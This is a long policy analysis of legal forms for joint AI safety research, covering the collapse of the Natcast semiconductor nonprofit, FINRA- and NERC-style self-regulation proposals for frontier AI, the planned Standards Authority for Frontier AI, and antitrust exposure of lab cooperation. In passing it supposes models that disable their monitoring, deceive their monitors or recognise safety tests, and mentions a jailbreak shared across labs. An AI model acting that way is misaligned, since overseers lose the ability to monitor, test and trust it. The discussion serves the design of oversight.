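### Natcast: a nonprofit that an agency helped to create

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 required the Commerce Department to establish a National Semiconductor Technology Center and operate it as a consortium with the private sector. In April 2023 the department said it expected a new, independent nonprofit to run the center. The department chose a five-member committee, which chose the trustees, and in October 2023 the trustees incorporated the nonprofit that became Natcast.

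The department wanted chip firms to see the operator as neutral and wanted the center to last for decades. One model was imec, a Belgian chip laboratory. *Trump Administration Overhauls CHIPS R&D Plans* (Zhang, 2025) reports that imec began in 1984 entirely on government money and by 2024 received 75% of its budget from industry.

Natcast signed up about 200 members, including Nvidia, Intel, Samsung and Google. *‘Semiconductor slush fund’* (Mui, 2025) puts their 2025 dues at $1,600 to $990,000. According to Goetzel, who spent more than a year planning Natcast's venture fund, the chipmakers TSMC and Micron had to join as a condition of their federal subsidies. A government could put similar pressure on AI labs that wanted federal contracts to join a safety research body, without passing a levy.

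On 16 January 2025, four days before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, Natcast and the department signed a ten-year agreement worth up to $7.4 billion. Natcast planned to do its own research, fund universities, invest about $500 million in start-ups, and open shared facilities in New York, California and Arizona.

On 25 August, Lutnick (2025), the new commerce secretary, wrote to Natcast's chief executive that the agreement was void and the department would not abide by it. About two weeks later, Natcast told its 110 employees that mass layoffs were starting. It had drawn only about $50 million of the promised money.

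### The government's legal case

Congress passed the Government Corporation Control Act in 1945 because agencies had been setting up corporations under state law and spending federal money through them with little oversight. Under the Act, an agency may "establish or acquire a corporation to act as an agency" only if a federal law specifically authorises it.

In *Whether the Creation of Natcast Violates the Government Corporation Control Act*, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2025) concluded that Natcast broke this rule. The Office, which interprets the law for the executive branch, had to consider whether Congress had authorised Natcast, whether the Commerce Department had established it, and whether it acted as an agency.

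**Authorisation.** The department could point to its duty to "establish" the center and to its broad power to make contracts and "other transactions". The Office thought both were too general. Congress can explicitly direct an official to found a corporation, as it did for the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health. The CHIPS and Science Act itself orders the energy secretary to establish a nonprofit foundation but contains no such order for the semiconductor center.

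**Establishment.** Private citizens signed Natcast's incorporation papers, so whether the department had established it depended on how much the department had influenced them. An agency may informally encourage people to form a corporation. The Office looked at the founders' links to the department, the support they received, and the department's role in writing the corporation's rules.

The department had given the trustees a 249-page guidebook, written partly by private lawyers it paid. It contained a draft certificate of incorporation, draft bylaws and more than a dozen internal policies, and the trustees adopted much of this with few changes. One trustee had been a senior adviser to the previous commerce secretary and had helped choose the selection committee, which then chose the adviser as a trustee.

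**Acting as an agency.** Natcast existed to do a job that Congress had given to the department, and it had no private money when it was founded. The department could reject some of its projects and reviewed its yearly financial plans. The Office doubted that these powers gave the department much practical control but decided that the other factors outweighed this doubt. It added that weak control could even be a reason to apply the Act more strictly, because Congress had wanted to stop corporations from spending public money without oversight.

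This makes it hard for an agency to control a corporation closely enough that the corporation's spending looks monitored, but not so closely that the corporation looks like an arm of the agency.

The Office's opinion said only that illegally creating Natcast could, in some circumstances, affect the validity of the department's contracts with it, but Lutnick's letter treated every agreement between them as void. He also objected that the January agreement required yearly payments and left out the government's usual right to end a contract for its own convenience. Natcast's supporters had wanted that sort of security so that long projects would not depend on each year's politics.

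### The reply

Natcast did not sue, so it never put a full defence before a court. Work Shift describes a letter to stakeholders in which Natcast said that the department reviewed its programmes weekly, monthly and quarterly, and approved its operating budget and major project spending. This is a good answer to the charge that Natcast was unaccountable, but not to the charge that Congress had never authorised it, and evidence of close supervision makes Natcast look more like an agency.

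A better legal reply starts from the Office of Legal Counsel's earlier, informal advice to the Biden administration that the plan complied with the Act, though the Office warned that the question was close and the legal risk considerable. That advice relied on a 2006 opinion about the settlement of a lumber dispute with Canada. Under the settlement, the US Trade Representative was to choose a group of private citizens, who would then choose the directors of a new foundation. The Office thought that this probably did not amount to establishing a corporation, partly because the directors could change the foundation's charter and bylaws.

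Natcast's founders followed almost the same route. In 2025 the Office withdrew the reasoning in its 2006 opinion. It pointed out that the opinion had not needed to decide the question, because the lumber foundation clearly would not act as an agency. It also argued that nearly every corporation can amend its bylaws, so if that freedom were enough to avoid the ban on establishing corporations, the ban would never apply.

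Former officials told Mui that they had followed the law cautiously and that the new administration had chosen the most aggressive way to end the arrangement. Under a separate agreement among several agencies, the commerce and defense secretaries could have ended it together. Commerce could also have replaced the operator, but only after showing that the operator had neglected its duties.

The government's claim that the department established Natcast seems strong, since a guidebook of that length and a hand-picked committee go well beyond encouragement. Its reading of the CHIPS and Science Act is also reasonable, although a court might have found more authority in the duty to set up a public-private consortium. The weakest part of the case is the claim that the contract had no legal force because Natcast was created illegally, especially since the Justice Department had previously approved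 the plan. The Office gave little weight to Natcast's reliance on that approval because some of Natcast's leaders had helped create the organization and, in the Office's view, knew the risk.

Natcast would probably have counted as private under *Lebron*, because the government kept no power to appoint its board. An agency can therefore lack the right to set up a corporation even if that corporation is private enough not to be bound by the First Amendment.

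Its members did little to save it. Many chip firms hoped for other federal money and were afraid to complain, according to one of Mui's sources, and some were soon discussing their own projects with the department. Frontier labs that sell to the government, or need its permission to export or build, might be just as quiet if an administration turned against their safety body.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the department that took over the center, invited proposals for projects of at least $10 million and warned applicants that it might ask for shares or royalties. In August 2026 Congress's audit agency, GAO, was still urging the department to set out its plans for semiconductor research (Jamison, *GAO Urges Commerce Department to Detail Plans for Semiconductor R&D Programs*, 2026). In October the department signed letters of intent to award up to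 $389 million to four companies (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 4 Companies*, 2026).

### What could an agency do without a new statute?

An agency that wanted an AI safety laboratory could still pay one that it had not created. The Office of Legal Counsel contrasted Natcast with a company whose earnings-sharing agreement with NASA it had approved in 2000. Private investors with no links to NASA had founded that company without NASA's encouragement. They wrote their own bylaws and had their own commercial reason to take part.

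AI labs could follow that example by choosing the directors, paying their own lawyers, incorporating the body and contributing substantial money before applying for a grant. SEMATECH's members followed roughly this order, incorporating four months before Congress authorised the federal match. The agency could say publicly that it would welcome such a body, but it should not pick the directors, draft the bylaws or become the only funder.

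The agency could also run the laboratory itself. The Act would not apply, because there would be no new corporation, but the AI labs would have to show their unreleased models directly to the government. The agency could instead ask Congress for a short provision authorising the corporation. That might take years, but Natcast took about 21 months to get from the department's first announcement to its long-term agreement, and lost almost everything seven months later.

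Goetzel draws two lessons that apply here. The first is that when officials involve themselves deeply in an independent body's governance and staffing, the next administration can more easily treat those choices as political. The second is that the body should be something private funders would keep paying for if the government left. Goetzel admits that this is hard, because early infrastructure usually needs a subsidy. A safety laboratory can at least avoid signing long leases that depend on public money it has not yet received. Natcast had leased space in California, and one of Zhang's sources expected it to pay a penalty for leaving early.

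### Japan, the European Union and New York

Other governments have given joint research a legal form without the uncertainty that Natcast faced. A 1961 Japanese law allowed firms to form research associations, which are nonprofit legal entities, with a ministry's approval. From 1976 to 1980, Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba used the law for a project on very-large-scale integration (VLSI), which packs far more circuits onto a chip. The project cost a little over ¥70 billion. The government provided about 40% of that, repayable if the results earned a profit.

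The five rivals shared a laboratory of about 100 researchers in Kawasaki, led by a scientist from a government laboratory, but did most of the project's work in their own laboratories. A general law like Japan's would suit AI labs because they could start and close an association without asking the legislature each time, but it would not make them put their best work into the shared research.

The European Union can create a joint undertaking, a public-private research body with its own legal personality, under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The Council, which represents the member governments, adopts a regulation that sets the body's purpose, budget and lifespan. The EU and the European drug industry's association founded the Innovative Medicines Initiative this way in 2008. The EU promised €1 billion in cash, and the companies promised to match it, mainly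 with staff time and other contributions in kind. The EU's money went to universities, small firms and other partners, and none went to the large drug companies.

One of its projects, eTOX, is unusually close to AI safety research. Thirteen competing drug companies contributed data from thousands of animal toxicity studies, most of them unpublished, to help predict which new drugs would be harmful. An outside organisation held the confidential data so that the companies did not have to show everything to one another. AI labs could similarly pool records of dangerous model behaviour. But the drug companies were sharing old studies, and the labs' pooled records would be of little use unless they covered current models.

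American states can also set up research bodies, and the Government Corporation Control Act, which covers only federal agencies, does not apply to them. In January 2024, New York's governor proposed Empire AI, a consortium that gives researchers a shared computing centre at the University at Buffalo. The initial plan was for more than $400 million, including up to $275 million from the state and the rest from universities and philanthropists. The members are universities and research institutes, so Empire AI is evidence that a state can provide expensive computers, but not that it can persuade rival AI labs to work together. A state also could not give the labs federal secrets or impose a levy on the national AI industry.

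### Would a charter suit a body that rival labs fund?

A government charter helps most where the labs cannot trust one another or themselves. Suppose four labs each pay $100 million a year and a fifth pays nothing but uses the results. The four have little power over the fifth under a private agreement, but a statute could make it pay. If the chartered body then found a serious flaw that all five labs shared, directors whom none of them had appointed could publish it, and the labs could not respond by closing the body or rewriting its mission.

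The main argument against a charter is that it replaces the labs' conflicts of interest with the government's. An administration that wanted faster AI development might dislike a warning as much as the labs did, and it could cut the body's budget or appoint more agreeable directors. Labs might also be less candid with a body that reported to the government, since an admission about a dangerous model could lead to regulation or a lawsuit. And a body with an American charter might struggle to get access to models from China, or even Europe.

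For research that the labs are willing to fund, the risks of a charter probably outweigh the benefits. The labs could instead appoint independent directors to a private body and accept public money for part of its work. A charter is easier to justify if important labs refuse to pay or keep suppressing results. Even then, the labs' payments should go directly to the body and cover its core staff and computers, so that an administration could not close it within weeks by withdrawing government money.

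## Could an industry body supervised by a government agency do the work?

A self-regulatory organisation, which writes and enforces an industry's rules under a government agency's supervision, could probably make every frontier lab run an existing safety test, but it would be an awkward place for the scientists who have to invent the test. Congress has relied on such organisations to regulate stockbrokers, futures traders, the electric grid and horse racing (Thomas, 2026, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*). Several leading 2026 proposals for AI copied this arrangement, but nearly all the evidence concerns standards bodies.

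### How FINRA regulates brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit corporation that regulates more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Its main predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, was founded in 1939, a year after Congress allowed brokers to form such associations supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). FINRA's power comes from the securities laws, and a nonprofit with identical bylaws but without that legal authority could not stop anyone from selling shares.

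Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to a registered association, and FINRA is the only general one. Its members fund it through fees on their revenue, trades and staff.

Suppose FINRA wants brokers to keep copies of the advice they send by text message. Its staff draft a rule, its board approves the draft, and FINRA files it with the SEC. The SEC publishes the proposal, takes comments, and decides whether it fits the securities laws. Some minor rules take effect on filing, though the SEC can suspend them. The SEC can also change FINRA's existing rules on its own initiative. If a broker then deletes its messages, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel it. An expelled firm can no longer deal with the public. The broker can appeal to a committee inside FINRA, then to the SEC, and then to a federal court.

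### How NERC regulates the electric grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes technical standards for the power grid, such as how far utilities must keep trees from high-voltage lines. It began in 1968 as a voluntary association. In August 2003 a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, partly because an Ohio utility had let trees grow into its lines. Investigators found that grid operators had violated several of NERC's voluntary standards. Congress made compliance compulsory in 2005, under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

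NERC's standards bind every company that owns, operates or uses the main power grid, even if it has never joined NERC. A statute can therefore bind a whole industry without requiring anyone to join. Electricity customers pay NERC's costs through their utilities, and FERC approves its budget. The maximum penalty is more than $1 million a day for each violation, and a company can appeal to FERC and then to a federal court.

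FERC has less power over NERC's rules than the SEC has over FINRA's. It can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to propose one on a particular subject, but it can't write one itself. Thomas points out that FERC also can't impose consequences if NERC's response is inadequate.

### The 2026 proposals

Early federal action against AI models was improvised. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations. Thomas, who had proposed a FINRA for AI in April, argues that neither the developers nor the government thought this approach was working.

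Google adopted the FINRA structure in a June framework and called its version a "FARO". In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published an essay calling for a standards body that the industry would fund and the federal government would supervise. He imagined winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, on its board, and wanted it running before the end of the year. Days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator, also modelled on FINRA, that would report to the SEC.

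The SEC has supervised self-regulatory organisations for longer than any other agency, but has never had to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Thomas says the SEC lacks the technical expertise and security clearances. Thomas would build the supervisor around the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that already tests models, and separate its testing work from the rest of NIST.

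Thomas's version is the most detailed. It would work as follows:

- **Who is covered.** At first, any developer that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would have to join. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so a model with 500 billion parameters would cross the line at about 33 trillion tokens. The supervisor would later replace this threshold with a test of what models can do.
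- **Who writes the rules.** The organisation's technical staff would draft them. The supervisor could also request a rule by a deadline, and impose its own if the response was inadequate.
- **What the rules require.** A model would have to pass a set of safety tests before deployment, even if only its developer's employees used it. Other staff would audit the developer's choice of data, its training methods and its monitoring after release.
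- **What happens in a dispute.** The two sides would first try to agree on a remedy. A developer that lost a formal decision could appeal to the board, the supervisor and finally a federal court.

The industry body would impose lighter sanctions, such as requiring extra tests, while the government agency would impose large fines or suspend a model. Each developer would also name safety officers, who might need a licence from the industry body to sign off on tests. These officers would have a professional reputation to protect outside the company, as actuaries do.

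Other proposals rely more on the government. OpenAI's June blueprint would strengthen CAISI, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). It would also write the main state AI laws into federal law and stop the states from adding their own. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a federal regulator that sets the standards itself, using evidence from industry and independent researchers, and may never lower them. The regulator could also act in an emergency that the standards did not cover, subject to prompt court review.

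The heads of the three labs have not settled on one approach. In June all three called for a US-led coalition on AI rules, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). Anthropic published its own framework for federal governance that month, but in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked companies to coordinate on testing and auditing themselves. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put more weight on international agreement, and Stan reports that he told the UN Security Council on 23 September that frontier AI needed both national and international standards. An American self-regulatory organisation could not provide international standards, although Google's framework suggests that countries could eventually accept each other's test results.

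Thomas concedes that Congress could give an ordinary regulator the same advantages, including freedom to pay engineers $1 million a year, but argues that it never does so in practice. Thomas also thinks a private board would be more independent. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, but could not remove the directors of a private organisation. The argument about pay is strong, but the one about independence is weaker. In Thomas's own design the supervisor must approve every rule and the budget, so an administration that wanted no rules could refuse to approve any.

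### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September 2026 that the three companies intended to found the Standards Authority for Frontier AI without government oversight. They had first wanted a public-private body, and the White House had drafted an executive order. The draft stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang objected to new regulation. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reports that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against the idea.

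*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives a fuller account of the plan. The White House told the three labs to agree on standards within the industry before the government did anything more. Besides its work on testing, incident reports and auditors, the Authority would spell out how labs should carry out their existing voluntary safety promises. This could be useful because each lab currently decides for itself what its promises require.

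The planners were still debating whether the Authority should test models itself. Some doubted that CAISI had enough resources for the testing frontier models now need and wanted to supplement its testing, but they had not worked out how to divide the work. They also had not decided who could join. They expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models out of the first round of assessments and include them later if their models became capable enough.

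The working group discussed people from both political parties for chief executive or chair. They included Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration on AI, Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, the founder of the testing nonprofit METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. The organisers had not yet approached everyone on the list. Barnes and Christiano would bring expertise in testing, though Christiano's board seat would raise a question about independence.

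The labs have not said publicly what legal form the Authority would take. A nonprofit with members seems most likely, since a standards body has no profits to divide and needs to admit newcomers easily. Legally, it would then resemble the Frontier Model Forum much more than FINRA. It could enforce only the rules its members had agreed to by contract, and members could resign.

The White House has meanwhile pursued a separate agreement with a wider group. On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to review their reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes Trump as calling it "morally binding". The accord left open the possibility of turning these steps into law. *White House's AI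 task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that a White House task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days to answer questions about federal policy.

In December the six companies accepted dates for these steps. Each will hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards by the end of January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the pledges remain voluntary. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* adds that the controls should keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. The labs will probably have to choose their auditors before the Authority exists to certify any. But the accord does include Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders had opposed the earlier plan.

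### Would the leading labs write rules that suit themselves?

Economists call this problem capture. One example is FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, which owned the Nasdaq stock market and also regulated the dealers who traded there. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers in many leading Nasdaq shares almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, at investors' expense. The SEC concluded in 1996 that the association had not policed its dealers properly and that they had too much influence over it. The association agreed to separate its regulatory work from the market and spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years.

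Supervision eventually worked in that case, but only after outsiders found the problem. Christie and Schultz could find it because Nasdaq's prices were public. Nobody outside a lab can check how its unreleased model behaves, so capture in AI could go unnoticed for longer.

Thomas argues that competition would keep an AI industry body honest, because each rule burdens some labs more than others and at least one lab will always want it enforced. This seems right when a single lab cuts corners, but it is much less convincing when a lax rule benefits all of them. Nasdaq's dealers competed with each other, but they all earned more from wide gaps between buying and selling prices. Thomas also proposes two better protections, a board with a majority of independent members and a supervisor that can write rules itself.

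*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) objects more broadly that a few executives and officials are settling these questions in private, without political accountability. It cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation. Independent directors would not fully answer the objection, since the public does not choose them either. A supervised body would at least have to publish its proposed rules if Congress copied the procedure for FINRA. The Authority would have no such duty unless its founders adopted one.

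### What happens to developers of open-weight models?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to models that they keep on their own computers. A standards body run by these companies could easily adopt rules that suit their business better than a rival's. For example, a requirement to monitor every user would cost OpenAI little, but the developer of an open-weight model could not comply, because it publishes the model's numerical parameters and anyone can run or modify the model on their own machines. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear this kind of barrier.

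The labs could reply that open-weight models are harder to control, because a developer can't withdraw one after finding a flaw. That justifies stricter tests before release, but not leaving their developers out of the discussion about what the tests should be.

Thomas would keep companies that deploy open-weight models outside the organisation and have the government supervisor write their rules. The supervisor would test models at public expense and keep a register of those that passed. A company that used a registered model would have to attest that it had not weakened the model's safeguards. This would stop the closed labs from writing their competitors' rules and spare small firms the cost of testing, but it would deny open-weight developers a vote that other American labs had. They might do better as members with their own seats.

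Foreign developers would also have no vote under Thomas's plan. Cloud companies could offer a foreign model in the United States only if their version complied with the rules. Thomas admits that determined individuals would get around this restriction, but expects it to work better for businesses.

### Can it enforce anything without a statute?

NERC's history suggests that voluntary standards fail when following them is expensive. Its members had a strong shared interest in avoiding a blackout and had agreed on what to do, but some still didn't do it. Frontier labs would be under more pressure, since a lab could lose its lead over competitors if safety tests delayed it by a few weeks.

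Expulsion would not deter a lab much either, because an expelled lab could go on selling its models, whereas a broker expelled by FINRA loses its business. The Authority could still do some good, since large customers might insist on a certified audit, and a public finding that a lab had broken its own promise would be embarrassing. Members could also agree in an ordinary contract to pay penalties, which a court could enforce, although a lab would be free not to sign.

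Thomas suggests an intermediate step that needs no new statute. The president would use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets companies cooperate for national defence, to sponsor a voluntary agreement among the labs. Their organisation would draft testing guidelines, CAISI would approve them, and federal agencies would buy AI only from developers that complied. The purchasing rule would give the labs a reason to take part, but a developer with few government customers could ignore it. Officials would also need to let the labs found the organisation themselves, to avoid the legal attack that ended Natcast's funding.

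### When can a private body make binding rules?

The Constitution limits how much power Congress can give an industry body. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers, together with the miners, set working hours that bound the rest of the industry. It objected that Congress had given some companies power over the affairs of their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a new law under which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. Under the resulting principle, which lawyers call the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help write the law only if a government agency has authority over it.

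Courts disagree about how much authority the agency needs over the industry body. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that Congress had given horse racing's self-regulatory organisation too much power, because the Federal Trade Commission could review its rules but not change them. Congress quickly gave the Commission power to change them. In 2024 the same court upheld the organisation's power to make rules under the revised law but rejected its power to enforce them. Other appeals courts had upheld both powers, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told the first court to reconsider. In a separate 2024 case, an appeals court in Washington temporarily barred FINRA from expelling the broker Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the expulsion.

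These decisions favour FINRA's design over NERC's as a template for AI, since the SEC can rewrite FINRA's rules and FERC can't rewrite NERC's. They also favour letting the supervisor review any order to withdraw a model before the order takes effect. Review would delay the withdrawal of a dangerous model, so the supervisor would need emergency powers of its own. Thomas would let the supervisor edit rules, but only on listed subjects and with stated reasons, so that a politically motivated agency could not take over the drafting.

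The doctrine limits a private body only when it binds companies that have not consented. It does not prevent Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from setting up the Authority as planned, because they would agree to its rules. It would hardly affect a research laboratory, which makes no rules.

### Would it do any research?

A supervised body would need to do some research to write good tests and replace those that new models learn to recognise. Thomas's organisation would have engineers for this, helped by specialists on loan from the labs. A hundred such staff at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, more than 30 times the Frontier Model Forum's recent revenue.

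Such a body would also have a right to examine unreleased models, whereas a jointly owned company would have to negotiate access with each lab. Under Thomas's plan, a lab that refused an examination could not deploy its model.

An investigation by NERC shows how a regulator can do research. In August 2016 a wildfire in California caused faults on several power lines, and about 1,200 megawatts of solar power unexpectedly shut off. NERC and its western regional partner investigated and found that many of the solar farms' inverters, which connect the panels to the grid, had misread the faults as a change in the frequency of the current. No single company was well placed to see this, because the problem affected equipment at many sites. An AI body could compare failures across labs and find a weakness common to all their models.

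It then took years to turn the finding into rules. NERC warned the industry in 2017, but FERC did not order a comprehensive set of binding standards for such equipment until 2023. Thomas expects an industry body to write rules faster than a government agency, and perhaps it would, but six years is far too long for a technology that changes every few months.

NERC's investigators were explaining a past accident, but most long-term research on the American grid takes place elsewhere, largely at the Electric Power Research Institute, a nonprofit that utilities founded in 1972, and at universities and national laboratories. Keeping research separate from enforcement helps because companies are more open with scientists who can't punish them. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration began asking pilots to report their own mistakes and near misses, but pilots were wary of telling the agency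 that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reporting system in 1976 and still runs it.

AI labs would have the same reason for caution. A lab might let visiting scientists study a model that had tried to disable its monitoring, but it would hesitate if their colleagues could block the model's release. Thomas would separate the staff who design tests from those who enforce them, which would help, but both groups would still report to one board. The organisation would also have a legal duty to inspect every new frontier model, and it might take money from research, which usually has no deadline, to finish inspections on time.

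The reported plans for the Authority do not include a laboratory. Even if it tested models itself, it would mostly apply methods that others had developed.

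## Does antitrust law favour one form over another?

American antitrust law gives frontier labs little reason to prefer a company to an association, because their legal risk depends mostly on what they agree to do together. Joint research is fairly safe in either form, while an agreement to delay the release of a model is risky in both. Form matters for a few narrower questions, such as whether a new body needs a merger filing.

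### Why is cooperation between rivals risky?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They condemn a few kinds of agreement "per se", without this weighing, because these almost always hurt customers. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output usually fall into this group.

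The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general, competitors and customers can all sue. A private plaintiff who wins normally receives triple damages. If ten million subscribers each lost $20, the defendants would owe $600 million instead of $200 million, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from a single lab.

The labs already face an antitrust suit. On 18 September 2026 four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had agreed to slow down AI development, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Six days earlier Dario Amodei had published an essay urging the industry to slow down, and the leaders of the other three companies had publicly agreed. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*,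 notes that the complaint is based on the companies' public statements. The plaintiffs will have to prove that these statements amounted to an agreement, since any lab may decide on its own to slow down. The case doesn't concern joint research, but it shows that labs can be sued before they have founded a joint body.

Putting joint work inside one company does not remove the antitrust risk. In *American Needle v. National Football League* (2010), the Supreme Court considered a company through which the league's 32 teams licensed their trademarks. The company had given Reebok the exclusive right to make hats with team logos, and another hat maker sued. The teams argued that they acted as a single business, which cannot conspire with itself. The Court disagreed because the teams were still competitors with separate interests in their own trademarks. A laboratory owned by Google and OpenAI would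 be in a similar position whenever its board made a decision that affected competition between the two.

A good motive is not much of a defence either. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court held that a defendant cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. The ruling is a serious problem for labs that want to slow down together, but much less of one for a shared laboratory. The laboratory could point to benefits that antitrust law recognises, such as new tests and less duplicated work, and could achieve them without restricting anyone's products.

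### What the NCRPA protects

The ventures in Majewski's study filed their contracts under a 1984 law now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act (NCRPA). Congress passed it because firms feared that the threat of lawsuits was holding back American technology.

The Act defines a joint venture as a group of activities, not as a type of organisation. According to the text that Felstead quotes, these activities include:

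- theoretical analysis and experiments
- developing or testing basic engineering techniques
- building and testing models and prototypes
- collecting, exchanging and analysing research information.

The venture may also set up research facilities, apply for patents and license its results. A venture in which labs jointly developed a test for deception, compared the test's results across their models and wrote up the findings would easily fit this definition.

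The first benefit is automatic. A court must judge the venture under the rule of reason, so a plaintiff cannot win by showing only that rivals made an agreement. To get the second benefit, the parties must file a notice with the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement. The notice must identify the parties and describe the venture's nature and objectives. A plaintiff who later sues over conduct within the scope of the notice can recover only actual damages. In the example above, the labs would owe $200 million plus interest and legal costs. The labs could recover their own legal fees if a suit was frivolous or in bad faith. Neither benefit gives the labs immunity, and a court can still order the venture to stop.

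The rule-of-reason protection does not require a company. Felstead points out that it covers anyone "making or performing a contract to carry out a joint venture", so an informal understanding may not qualify. But a shareholders' agreement, an association's research agreement and a simple contract between three labs would all qualify.

The Act does not protect competitors that exchange information about prices, costs, sales or marketing, unless the venture reasonably requires it. It also does not protect agreements to divide markets, agreements that restrict how a member markets or provides its own products, or most agreements that limit a member's research outside the venture. For example, labs could agree to fund a shared team that studies deception, but they would lose the Act's protection if they promised to close their own teams.

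Whether the body does research or sets standards matters more here than whether it is a company or an association. Since 2004 the Act has also covered standards development organisations, but only those whose procedures are open, balance the interests involved, and allow for appeals. A body in which three labs wrote standards for everyone else might not qualify. Even if it did, the limit on damages would protect the organisation but generally not the firms that helped write its standards. In a research venture that has filed a notice, the limit protects the labs too. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would therefore leave its founders more exposed to damages than a shared laboratory would.

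The European Union has its own exemption for research agreements, which Felstead suggests as a subject for further study. Under Commission Regulation 2023/1066, competitors may do research together without a case-by-case assessment if their combined share of the relevant market is no more than 25% and all have full access to the final results. The leading labs together would almost certainly exceed 25%. Their agreement could still be legal, but they would have to show that its benefits outweighed its harm to competition and that customers received a fair share of those benefits. The access condition is still a useful guide, and MCC's practice of showing results only to the firms that had paid for a programme would be hard to reconcile with it. The exemption also excludes agreements to limit output, so it would not cover a joint delay.

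### Could a standing body file once?

*Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, published in August 2026 by the law and policy website Just Security, makes the main argument that the NCRPA doesn't suit AI labs. It argues that safety work often has to begin quickly and informally, when a researcher notices a danger that may affect other companies' models. A formal contract takes too long, and without one the labs have nothing to notify. In-house lawyers therefore tell researchers not to contact their counterparts at other labs, or take so long to review the request that the researchers give up. Startups with few lawyers have an even harder time.

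This is a good objection to using the Act for one project at a time, but a weaker one to using it for a permanent research body, because the labs could sign one agreement and file one notice when they founded it. If the notice described a programme of research into measuring deception and dangerous capabilities, the body's scientists could begin a new experiment within that programme immediately. The body would file again when a lab joined or left, or when it moved into a new field.

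Suppose a researcher at OpenAI finds a jailbreak and suspects that it also works on Claude and Gemini. The researcher could send it to the shared laboratory, whose staff would test the other models and warn their developers. Calling a friend at Anthropic instead would probably be lawful, but the labs might have to defend the call without the Act's protection.

The labs could get this advantage without incorporating anything. A long-term contract could support the same notice, and so might the Forum's information-sharing agreement, to the extent that the exchange counts as research. But a body with its own staff makes it easier to stay within the notice. Its lawyers can write rules about what scientists may tell the labs, and it can keep a record of who learned what. Scientists who don't work for any of the labs also have less reason to tell one lab another's launch date.

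The notice would not cover everything the founders might want. For example, labs that lent their best researchers to the body would be tempted to promise not to hire one another's staff. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Google, Apple and four other technology companies over agreements not to recruit each other's employees. Four of the companies, including Google, later paid $415 million to settle employees' claims. A short ban on hiring people away from a particular joint project would be easier to defend than a general one, but the notice might not cover either.

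### Agreeing to delay a model

If a shared laboratory discovered that every lab's next model could deceive its monitors, the labs would want to know whether they could legally agree to hold the models back. Felstead discusses four versions of a coordinated pause that the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023.

In the first version, each lab decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure. This carries little antitrust risk because the labs have no agreement. In the second, the labs sign a contract to all pause when one model fails a set of tests. A court could easily treat this contract as an agreement to restrict output and hold it per se illegal, and the NCRPA would not help.

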